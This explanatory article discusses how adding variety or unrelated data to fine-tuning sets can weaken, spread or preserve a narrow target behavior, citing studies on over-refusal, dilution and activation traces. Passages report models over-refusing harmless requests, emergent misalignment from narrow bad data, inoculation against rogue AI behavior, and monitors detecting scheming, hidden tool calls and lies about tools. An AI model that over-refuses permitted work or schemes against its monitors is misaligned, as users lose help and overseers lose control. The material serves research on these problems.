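# Why broadening fine-tuning data can erode a narrowly specified target behavior

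## What fine-tuning data specifies, and what it means to broaden it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a relatively small, chosen set of data, usually to make the model act in a particular way. Companies fine-tune models to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests, keep a house style or work in a specialist field. Safety researchers do it to study where good and bad dispositions come from. The target behavior is what the developer wants the model to do after fine-tuning. Fidelity is how closely and how often the trained model shows that behavior as specified, without falling short of it or overdoing it.

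Developers often add variety to fine-tuning data, hoping that the target behavior will hold up in situations the examples don't cover. This frequently works, but sometimes the added variety weakens the behavior. Sometimes, too, a very uniform set of examples changes how the model behaves on subjects far from those in the examples. Both outcomes are easier to understand given that examples specify little about how a model should behave, and that "broader data" can mean at least five different things.

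### The training methods in outline

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by jumbled dates and fragments of web text. Tülu 3, a model that has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Some developers add midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that usually uses documents.

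Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and changes the data. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the optimizer raises the probability of that response token by token. SFT therefore contains no examples of what to avoid. Preference training does: each item holds two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without any separate scoring model. Write r(y) for the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of response y under the model in training and its probability under a frozen copy. The loss for one pair is then

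−log σ( β [ r(better) − r(worse) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. Only the gap between the two responses enters the formula. As Lambert points out, the probability of both often falls, the worse one further, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

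In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a second model fitted to human preferences or an automatic check of, for example, whether a math answer is correct.

Any of these methods can adjust all the weights or only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where W stays frozen, B and A are much smaller trained matrices, and γ is a scaling constant. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. The supervised comparison used prediction loss, so it doesn't show whether the two methods spread a behavior equally far.

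Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated articles, reports or stories instead of dialogues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to implant a single false claim, such as a set of wrong cake-baking tips. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a similar volume of 20.5 million tokens in about 9,600 longer documents. A model trained this way tends to answer questions in conversation as if the claim were true.

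### Why examples leave most behavior open

For example, a developer might want an assistant to refuse only requests for help getting into a locked room, building or container that belongs to somebody else, and to answer everything else as before, including questions about the user's own jammed filing cabinet. The developer writes 500 forbidden requests, pairs each with a polite refusal and runs SFT. The trained model then refuses all 100 new requests of the same kind.

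That result fits the rule the developer had in mind, but it fits equally well with refusing whenever a lock comes up, refusing whenever a message opens with "Can you help me", or refusing everything. All these rules produce the same output on the 500 training examples, and also on the 100 test examples, because those were made the same way.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Underspecification can occur without the more familiar problem of a misleading cue, such as the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which a skin-cancer classifier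 relied on. The team retrained the same systems, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Ordinary test scores stayed about the same, but scores on specially designed stress tests varied in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals can spread to harmless requests that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. A language model rewrote harmful requests from a safety training set, removing the harmful intent but keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After SFT on refusals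 alone, it refused 100%. The study detected refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude method but does not account for a jump of that size. Researchers call this problem over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the everyday example of a model refusing to answer "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

Many rules can fit the same training data, and chance partly determines which one a model learns. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes how McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model, BERT, 100 times on the same sentence-comparison task from different random starting points. The results were similar on familiar data but varied widely on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is unlike the training examples.

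Pretraining matters too, perhaps more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models, differing only in random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned every model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each training item, the four cities came either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two regions. The median model reached 89% accuracy on items of the training kind. On mixed items, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and for most models a new fine-tuning seed changed little. In a separate version of the setup, building the true map coordinates into the network raised accuracy on mixed items from 17% to 90%. These are toy models in a toy world, but the same fine-tuning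 data produced quite different behavior outside the training cases, depending on how the model already represented the cities.

Fine-tuning can change behavior that the examples don't cover. *Narrow finetuning is different*, an essay by safety researchers, explains that when the data are narrow, the loss doesn't measure most of the model's behavior, so nothing in training corrects odd changes there. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model shows broadly harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

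Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, go further and prove that, under certain conditions, some change elsewhere must happen. They define spillover as the average squared change in the model's outputs on other inputs. Leaving out technical factors, their bound reads

spillover ≥ c × overlap² × (average squared change on the fine-tuning examples)

with c a constant. The overlap measures how strongly the weight changes that fit the examples also move outputs on the other inputs. If it is well above zero, fitting the examples forces a change elsewhere, and keeping the weight changes small does not prevent it, because their direction does the damage. The proof covers squared-error loss and a handful of examples, and the tests used linear and simple nonlinear models, so it gives a reason to expect spillover in large language models rather than an estimate of its size.

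### Five ways to broaden the data

Suppose the developer of the lock-refusing assistant now has a budget for more data.

The easiest way to broaden the data is to add unrelated examples to the same run, such as recipes, programming help and history questions, each with an ordinary answer. Spreading these examples through the target data is called interleaving. Training on recipes discourages the model from refusing everything, but does much less to discourage it from refusing whenever a lock comes up, since no recipe mentions one. When Xue and colleagues mixed in harmless examples and gave them four-fifths of the weight in the loss, their model still refused 71% of the harmless rewrites. It refused 45% of the loosest paraphrases, so it had partly learned to refuse requests that resembled the training requests.

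Unrelated data can also weaken the target behavior by training the model toward other behavior, an effect called dilution. Whether this is harmful depends on the target. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, adding unrelated text reduced the model's focus on the implanted subject, but it also affected how far the model's answers agreed with the false claim. By contrast, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* explains that Apollo Research left ordinary web text out of some runs because its researchers wanted the implanted claim to come up during their tests.

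The developer could instead use the same recipes and programming help in a second run, after training on the refusals. The total data would be the same, but no example in the second run would train the model to refuse, so the loss would not measure a drift away from refusing. Forgetting is the weakening of a learned behavior by later training.

Another plan is to keep training only on refusals but vary the context. The forbidden requests also appear under different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), in the twentieth turn of a chat, or in a file the model opens during another task. These examples are evidence against rules such as "refuse only in the first message".

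Varying only the wording is a more modest change. The developer keeps the context the same but rephrases the request for help with the neighbor's shed in thirty ways and the refusal in ten. How much this helps is uncertain, and the evidence from documents is mixed. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues rewrote SDF documents to test which features made a model adopt an implanted claim. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made little difference, while replacing technical language with plain language weakened the effect somewhat. Consistency between the documents mattered much more than realism.

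These additions don't change the rule itself. The developer can instead add examples or details to the specification to settle open cases, such as whether the model should answer a landlord who asks how to enter a tenant's flat, or a parent whose toddler has locked the bathroom door, and whether a refusal should suggest calling a locksmith. Each answer makes the rule more precise but also gives the model more to learn.

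Xue and colleagues compared additions of this kind with unrelated data. They trained one model on refusals plus about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and another on the same refusals plus 248 harmless requests built from the wording of the harmful ones. The Alpaca model refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems, while the model trained on the matched requests refused 1%. On harmless requests that look harmful, refusals fell from almost 100% to 59%. The quantity of added data cannot explain these improvements, because the matched set was about ninety times smaller. However, on one benchmark of harmful requests, the share that got past the refusal rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

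### Three things to measure

Whether any of these additions "helped" depends on what the developer measures afterwards.

To measure fidelity on the specified cases, the developer needs both the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses and the share of permitted requests that it answers. With only the first measure, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Generalization concerns cases that the data did not cover. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer one way to put a number on it. They train a behavior under a single system prompt, test it under many, and compute

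narrowness = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is the average score for the behavior, leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for it. If the assistant refuses 95% of forbidden requests under its training prompt and 30% on average elsewhere, its narrowness is 65 points. For a safety rule that is bad news. For a joke that belongs to one playful character it is what the developer wants.

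Across 120 fine-tuned models, Zhao and colleagues found that the further the training prompt's persona was from the model's default persona, the more the learned behavior stayed confined to the context in which the model learned it. A persona is a cluster of traits that a model represents together and can act out as one character. The correlations between persona distance and narrowness were 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used.

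Apart from the data, the choice of which layers to update can also affect whether behavior learned on the training subject spreads beyond it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a consistent relationship between behavior on the training subject and its spread when the whole network was updated. Updating only the last three layers could keep the learned behavior without the unsafe spread.

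Persistence under later training is how much of the target behavior remains after the developer or a customer trains the model further on other data. Measuring it requires repeating the earlier tests after that training.

The three can move in opposite directions. The figures in this table are invented, and each is the percentage of cases the assistant handles correctly.

| Training data | Specified cases | New cases | Specified cases after later training |
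|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples, one context | 95 | 58 | 70 |
| The same, spread over ten contexts | 90 | 83 | 76 |
| The original examples plus detailed border cases | 98 | 69 | 52 |

Training on ten contexts lowers the score on the specified cases by five points and raises it on new cases by twenty-five. Training on the border cases gives the best score on the specification at first, but the worst after further training. A developer who looked only at the first column of figures would reject the ten contexts, which might well be a mistake.

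The amount matters as well as the kind. A result is non-monotonic if it improves and then worsens, or the reverse, as one factor increases. For example, training on ten contexts might raise the score on new cases, while training on a hundred lowers it again. The factor can also be training time. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), scores outside the training subject first dropped and then recovered as SFT on long worked solutions continued. Stopping at the lowest point would have suggested that the training did not generalize. An experiment has to test at least three amounts to detect such a reversal.

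## Measured cases in which more or more varied data stops helping

A developer can add more examples of a kind the training set already contains, or add new kinds. Researchers have measured gains that stop or reverse in both cases. The sharper reversals come from experiments that increased only the amount of data.

### More examples of the same kind

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, studied closed-book question answering, in which a model answers factual questions from memory. To measure what each of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights already knew, they had the pretrained model complete sentences about every fact in the training pool many times. They sorted the facts into five groups by the share of correct completions, then fine-tuned separate models on each group, using training sets of 60 examples up to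 the whole group. All the training facts concerned the same ten location-related topics, so the larger sets were not broader in subject.

Accuracy rose between 60 and 240 examples and then usually fell. The study's headline figure, a loss of up to 14% at 1,920 examples, is a difference of 13.69 percentage points between two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. One was trained on 1,920 facts the model had never got right, and the other on 240 facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. When both training sets contained only facts the model had never got right, the loss was 8.86 points.

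Familiar facts did much less damage. The table gives accuracy for the Llama 3 8B models that the team later examined in detail. These figures appear to come from individual runs, so they differ a little from the averages above.

| Correct completions before fine-tuning | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, most-changed 20% of weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
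| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

The paper's explanation is that the extra training moves the model needlessly far from its pretrained state. It compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and pretrained models gave to the first token of an answer, using facts the pretrained model knew well. The gap shrank as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240. With more examples it widened, most of all after training on little-known facts, and accuracy fell as it did.

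That is only a correlation, but the last column of the table shows the results of an intervention. The team restored the pretrained values of the 20% of weights that fine-tuning had changed most. This undid more than 90% of the total change and improved all five models, so most of the change had evidently contributed nothing to recall. But that change doesn't account for the whole reversal. The same reset raised the model trained on 240 never-correct facts from 55.3 to 59.1, which is still four points above the 1,920-example model after its reset.

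Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned more than a thousand models, each with about 7 billion weights, on public datasets of general instructions, code, math and older language tasks. For three of the base models, they compared training on 1,000 and 20,000 examples and found that the larger sets gave no consistent advantage in accuracy. With only two sizes, the comparison could not detect a peak between them. As Ye and colleagues also found, training text that the base model could already predict well tended to produce larger gains.

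O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested nine amounts of data, enough to trace a curve. Their technique is meant for fine-tuning data that teach both something useful and something harmful. Before fine-tuning, they midtrain the model on synthetic documents about a "quarantine" mode, which has its own newly invented token. In these documents, AI systems behave badly inside the mode, and commentary attributes this behavior to the mode. They then fine-tune the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, under a system prompt that places the model in the mode, and test it without that prompt. They hope the model will give dangerous advice only in the mode but keep harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German, outside it.

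This partly worked on Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights. Misaligned answers to new advice questions fell to 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but had not been trained on the documents. On six broader tests, the average fell from 41% to 17%. The harmless styles also carried over. However, inoculation prompting, which tells the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, did at least as well with far fewer resources.

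In the nine-model comparison, the team varied the quantity of quarantine documents from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens and used the same recipe to write them. Ten million tokens had little effect. Misalignment then fell steeply, reaching its lowest point at 300 million tokens, with rates of 26% on advice questions and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates were back up to 38% and 26%. Even so, every model with at least 100 million tokens stayed well below the one with no documents.

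O'Brien and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, which they did not test. Each document depicts bad behavior and also restricts it to the quarantine mode, but other research has found that models learn negations and conditions poorly from documents. With enough exposure, the model may learn the behavior more strongly than the restriction.

They also did only one midtraining run at each size, so chance may have affected the results. The 300-million-token model in the comparison was in effect a repeat of their main model with newly drawn documents, and it scored 26% and 19%, compared with 21% and 17% for the main model. The twelve-point rise on the advice questions looks real next to the five-point difference between these near-identical runs, but two runs are too few to be sure. When the team taught the dangerous advice with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, the repeat did far worse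 than the original. They concluded that whether the boundary holds depends on chance as well as corpus size.

### More kinds of example

Variety is easy to measure in translation because one can count the language pairs. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, Stap and Monz (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower, a model with extra pretraining for translation, on 10, 30 or 132 directions, counting German to Korean and Korean to German separately. The 10 directions linked English with five other languages that Tower already supported well, the 30 covered every pair among those six, and the 132 added six less-supported languages, such as Czech and Japanese. Any output in the wrong language scored zero.

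The model trained on 132 directions scored highest in every comparison. Its lead on the well-supported pairs was tiny, at 0.880 against 0.876 for the model trained on ten directions, but the more specialized model might have been expected to win there. The gains on less-supported pairs were large. Before fine-tuning, the model's output was in the wrong language 65% of the time on pairs of two less-supported languages. Training on the thirty well-supported directions, which include none of those pairs, cut this to 31%, and training on all 132 cut it to zero.

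With 272 directions, pairs of less-supported languages kept improving, while well-supported pairs declined slightly. Stap and Monz conclude that diversity helps only up to a point. For the well-supported pairs, 132 was the best of the four numbers they tried, so the peak could lie anywhere between 30 and 272. A developer who looked only at the average over all languages could easily miss the decline, and one who cared only about German and Chinese would have done better with fewer than 272 directions.

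In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether varied training data helps a monitor recognize kinds of misbehavior it has never seen. A monitor is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe. The team trained it on ordinary safety data and collected seven other sets of conversations, each showing a failure missing from that data.

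Adding one of these sets to the training data often improved results on another, but sometimes only because the two were alike. To test whether variety itself helped, Feng and colleagues held out one failure at a time and used the other six sets in two ways. They trained six monitors, each with one set added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They also trained a single monitor with all six sets added. If the single monitor catches more, it has learned something from the combination that the six monitors did not learn separately.

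The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Held-out failure | No added sets | Any of six single-set monitors | One monitor, six added sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
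| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |

Variety helped a great deal with scheming, where the combined monitor did best in all six models tested. It also helped with hidden tool calls here, though not in the two larger Qwen models. It made almost no difference to sycophancy, and insecure code remained almost undetectable. On jailbreaks, the combined monitor did worse than the six separate ones in five of the six models. In two of the Gemma models, it caught fewer controlling conversations than the monitor with no added sets, by about three points.

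The comparison somewhat favors the six separate monitors because each one's threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they can flag up to 6%. This makes the result on scheming more impressive and the losses on jailbreaks less serious.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a benefit from variety. Their main corpus mixed three kinds of bad behavior: risky advice, AI systems going rogue, and AI systems helping malicious people. In the reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice, misalignment stayed close to zero outside the quarantine mode in every run based on this mixed corpus. Corpora of about the same size that covered only one of the three kinds slowed the spread of misalignment but did not reliably prevent it.

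Fitting one law to all these cases would be a mistake, because the declines may well have four different causes. Ye and colleagues added facts, Stap and Monz added tasks, Feng and colleagues trained classifiers, and O'Brien and colleagues used documents that contain both a behavior and its restriction. Training a model to a precise degree of risk aversion and diluting an implanted false fact with unrelated text each raise another problem.

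### Why such a curve is easy to misread

The total number of training examples is the number of target examples plus the number of added examples, so no experiment can change one of these three numbers and hold the other two fixed. Suppose the developer with 500 examples of refusing lock-related requests considers adding recipes. With a fixed budget of 2,000 examples, 1,500 recipes would take the place of 1,500 more refusals, and a drop in fidelity could come from the recipes or from the missing refusals. With no fixed budget, adding 1,500 recipes to the 500 refusals would make the run four times as long, and the longer training could be responsible for the drop.

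The knowledge study confounds the amount of data with the length of training. Ye and colleagues trained for one pass through the data with eight examples per update, so 240 examples meant 30 updates and 1,920 examples meant 240 updates. O'Brien and colleagues also kept their other settings fixed, so their models with more documents trained for longer.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on many different examples with training on fewer examples repeated more often, for the same number of updates. The experiments used long worked solutions to train two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On math and science benchmarks, fewer examples repeated more often gave better results at every update budget. Someone who had compared large and small datasets after a single pass through each could have credited the new examples with an improvement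 that came from more updates.

Some comparisons also change variety and quantity at the same time. The combined monitor for scheming trained on about 9,200 added conversations, while no single-set monitor had more than 2,203, so part of its advantage could come from having more added data in one model. In the quarantine experiments, the single-subject corpora were too small to fill the 300 million tokens, so the team repeated them more than three times. The mixed corpus needed hardly any repetition, so its success may reflect either the three subjects or the larger number of different documents.

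The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also complicates comparisons between dataset sizes. Many developers use a schedule that lowers it gradually to zero by the end of the run, so the thirtieth update barely changes the weights in a run of 30 but is nearly full-sized in a run of 240. Harada and colleagues used a constant rate when they compared dataset sizes to avoid this. But a constant rate may still suit one model or dataset better than another. Feng and colleagues suspect that shared settings limited the performance of their largest Gemma monitor. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their method on the 120-billion-weight model. It was not consistently effective on a smaller model and gave mixed results on a larger one.

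The format of the data can matter as much as its content. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded a model both for dangerous advice and for obeying formatting rules, such as a ban on exclamation marks. The misalignment became partly tied to the rules, so adding similar rules to the test questions increased it even though the prompt didn't mention the quarantine mode. In the SFT experiment, telling the model it was "in sandbox mode" raised misaligned advice from 21% to 38%. Testing only with plain questions would have missed both effects.

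Response length also matters because longer responses contain more tokens and so usually carry more weight in the loss. If a run has equal numbers of one-line refusals and page-long recipes, most of its training tokens come from the recipes. Length can also distort test results. Ye and colleagues cut answers off after 16 tokens, which is sensible for short facts but would penalize a model that had learned to write an introduction before its answer. Harada and colleagues found only a modest relationship between the average length of the training texts and performance.

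The choice of judge or scoring rule can change the apparent size of an effect. Stap and Monz gave no credit for a good translation into the wrong language, so much of the measured gain on less-supported language pairs comes from choosing the right language rather than translating better. When a language model grades the answers, added data that changes the tone of the answers may also change the grades. A judge could also overstate misalignment by counting garbled answers as malicious, so in one of the tests O'Brien and colleagues used, the judge marks incoherent answers separately.

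A curve with one run per point may be mostly noise. In the reinforcement learning experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, runs that differed only in random seed began to misbehave several hundred training steps apart, and some never did. Three or four such runs, each with more data than the last, could easily produce a peak by chance.

### An experiment that separates variety from quantity

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors, so the effect of each can be measured while the others are held constant. Suppose the developer wants to know whether it helps to spread the lock examples over more contexts, such as different system prompts. The two factors are the number of contexts and the number of different examples, each with three levels. Every run shows the model 32,000 examples, counting repeats.

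| Different examples | Times the model sees each | Per context, with 1 context | Per context, with 10 | Per context, with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |

Three random seeds for each of the nine combinations makes 27 runs, which is feasible with a small model and LoRA. The seed should determine both which examples go into the set and their order. To guard against over-refusal, half of the examples in every set should be permitted requests, with responses about as long as the refusals. The learning rate should stay constant so that the developer can also test each model partway through, after 8,000 examples, and learn about the effect of training length without extra runs.

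Within each row, the total number of examples and the amount of repetition stay the same while the number of contexts changes. If fidelity falls at 100 contexts in the top row but not in the bottom one, variety itself is probably harmless and five examples per context are too few. If fidelity falls in every row, that would suggest variety itself is harmful, at least up to 8,000 examples.

Down a column, the variety of contexts stays the same while the number of different examples grows and each one is repeated less. The early test, after 8,000 training examples, helps separate these two changes. A model with 2,000 different examples has been trained on each one four times by then, while a model with 8,000 different examples needs 32,000 training examples to reach the same repetition. Comparing the two models at equal repetition, and then at equal training length, shows whether a difference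 follows the repetition or the amount of training.

To study unrelated data, the developer can keep the 500 lock examples and the length of the run fixed, and fill the rest of the run with recipes alone, a hundred different subjects, or repeats of the lock examples. If recipes and mixed subjects lower fidelity by the same amount relative to the repeats, the variety of the added data is not the cause. In either experiment, every model should answer the same test questions, in several formats, and a person should check some of the judge's verdicts for each combination. Scores for specified cases and new cases need to stay separate, because a single average would hide the kind of split that Stap and Monz found at 272 directions.

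## How unrelated data in the same run dilutes a behavior

Suppose the developer of the lock-refusing assistant spreads recipes through the refusals. The optimizer then minimizes a weighted average of two losses:

L = (1 − w) L_target + w L_other

L_target is the average loss on the refusals, L_other is the average loss on the recipes, and w is the recipes' share of the weight. Longer responses usually count for more, so w can be far above the recipes' share of the examples.

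The amount of behavior lost usually doesn't equal w. For example, a run with two-thirds recipes usually won't leave a third of the refusals. A very small model is enough to show why.

### A one-parameter illustration

Let a single number θ stand for the target behavior, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the behavior exactly as specified. The target data have the loss a(θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The other data have the loss bθ²/2, which is lowest at 0. The constants a and b set how steeply each loss rises as θ moves away from its preferred value. At the minimum of the mixture the two pulls cancel:

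(1 − w)a(θ − 1) + wbθ = 0

so the best value is

θ* = (1 − w)a / ((1 − w)a + wb)

When w = 2/3, which means two other examples for each target example if all have the same length, θ* depends only on b. If b = 0, the fit to the other data does not depend on θ, and θ* stays at 1. If b = 0.1a, θ* falls to 0.83, and if b = a, it falls to 0.33. The table also includes a smaller and a much larger amount of other data.

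| Other examples per target example | b = 0 | b = 0.1a | b = a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

These figures are only illustrative, since a real model has billions of weights and its losses are not parabolas. But in a real model too, other data dilute a behavior only where they pull on the direction that the behavior depends on. In the example, any amount of data with no pull in that direction leaves θ* at 1, while data with a weak opposing pull move it far from 1 once there is enough of them.

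A fine-tuning run also changes a model in many ways at once. Training on recipes strongly reduces a general tendency to refuse but barely affects refusals of lock requests, so adding recipes could remove the unwanted general refusals while preserving the intended ones.

Unrelated data can also slow training. With b = 0 and w = 2/3, the average update moves θ toward 1 only a third as fast as it would without the recipes. A run of fixed length may therefore end before θ gets there, which looks like dilution even though the optimum hasn't moved. A run three times as long makes up the difference. Something like this slowdown appears in *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, which use a model's internal workings to determine what it has learned. *Pando* interleaved one general example with every four examples of a car-purchase task. At the greatest of the task's four depths, training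 became so slow that the paper left that depth out of the comparison.

### The theme that narrow data leaves switched on

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study that implanted false cake-baking tips, provides direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a model in more than one way and that unrelated data affect these changes unequally. It covers 33 fine-tuned models: 20 with an implanted false claim, six trained on dangerous advice, six trained to play a guessing game around a secret word, and one that acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

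Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They computed the difference between the two versions' activations in the middle layer, then averaged it across the texts for each of the first five tokens. The opening words of a random web page have nothing to do with cakes, so if the training had affected only how the model handles cakes, the average difference should contain no sign of them.

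The subject of the fine-tuning data was easy to identify from these differences. The researchers used a tool called Patchscope, which inserts such a difference into the model and records which tokens the model then predicts. Averaged over each type of fine-tuning and each model, 20% to 80% of the top twenty tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The researchers also added a scaled-up difference to the activations while the model was writing. When asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model produced a heading about a cake-baking method, and a model trained on risky financial advice suggested tripling the risk.

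To check that the patterns they saw weren't just noise, the researchers gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 that did not know the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with fifty questions.

The study attributes the trace to a form of overfitting. Every document in the run is about cakes, so the optimizer can lower the loss on all of them by making the model predict text about cakes in every context. Learning when to predict such text would not lower the loss further.

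The researchers tested this explanation by removing the trace and measuring what happened to the loss. Write δ for the average activation difference at one position. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with

P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ and discards the rest, and the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. The formula therefore resets the activations' component along δ to its value in the original model and keeps all other changes from fine-tuning.

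On the fine-tuning documents, this raised the loss in all three models tested, so the constant theme had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the theme had been making their predictions worse there. For comparison, removing directions built from pairs of randomly chosen activations had almost no effect in these two models. The result for Gemma 3 1B on web text is unclear. The loss rose slightly, but about as much as it did for the random directions, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's activations so much that any swap was disruptive.

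In the toy example, the theme is a direction in which both a and b are well above zero. Training on the target documents moves the model toward the theme, and training on ordinary text, if the run includes any, moves it back.

### Adding web text to the false documents

In the next experiment, the researchers kept the 40,000 false documents and added up to 80,000 texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, when fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Even 4,000 web texts, one for every ten false documents, weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name even the general subject for any of the models. With two web texts per false document, adding the activation difference to the models barely made their writing more like the fine-tuning data, although a few relevant tokens still appeared in Qwen.

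The researchers measured the implanted belief by averaging scores from three tests: choosing between a true and a false statement, answering open questions on the subject, and judging which of two descriptions of the world was more likely to be correct. As they added web text, the average fell only slightly in Qwen and Gemma. In Llama, where the trace had already vanished at a ratio of 1 to 0.1, the belief weakened much more.

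The toy can explain why the belief mostly survived. Few web pages discuss the right oven temperature for a cake, so b is close to zero for the false claim itself. The toy doesn't explain well why the trace disappeared so quickly. At a ratio of 1 to 0.1, cutting θ* to a tenth would require b = 90a, so web text would have to pull against the theme ninety times as strongly as the cake documents pull toward it. A likelier explanation, which the toy leaves out, is that the model can learn to expect cakes only after some sign that the text is about cakes. That fits both kinds of data, and a few thousand web texts may be enough to teach it.

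It is not known why Llama lost more of the belief. Perhaps its agreement with the false claim depended partly on the constant theme, so removing the theme weakened the agreement. This could be tested with existing tools by resetting the theme in the Llama model trained without web text and checking whether its belief score falls. If it does, some of what looked like belief was only a tendency to return to the subject.

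Every model was trained on the same 40,000 false documents, so the weaker belief can't be explained by exposure to fewer of them. However, the models with the most web text trained for three times as many steps, and the study has no run that fills the extra steps with repeated cake documents. Extra length can hardly explain the effect of adding 4,000 web texts, though, since that made the run only a tenth longer. For the longest runs, the researchers repeated the test that resets the theme. The reset affected the loss on the false documents about half as much as it did in the models without web text. More training should have moved the models further from the original and made the reset more disruptive, so the comparison probably understates how much the web text weakened the theme.

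Using fewer false documents also reduced the trace in Qwen, but it again weakened the belief. Mixing seems the better method, at least for models that respond as Qwen and Gemma did.

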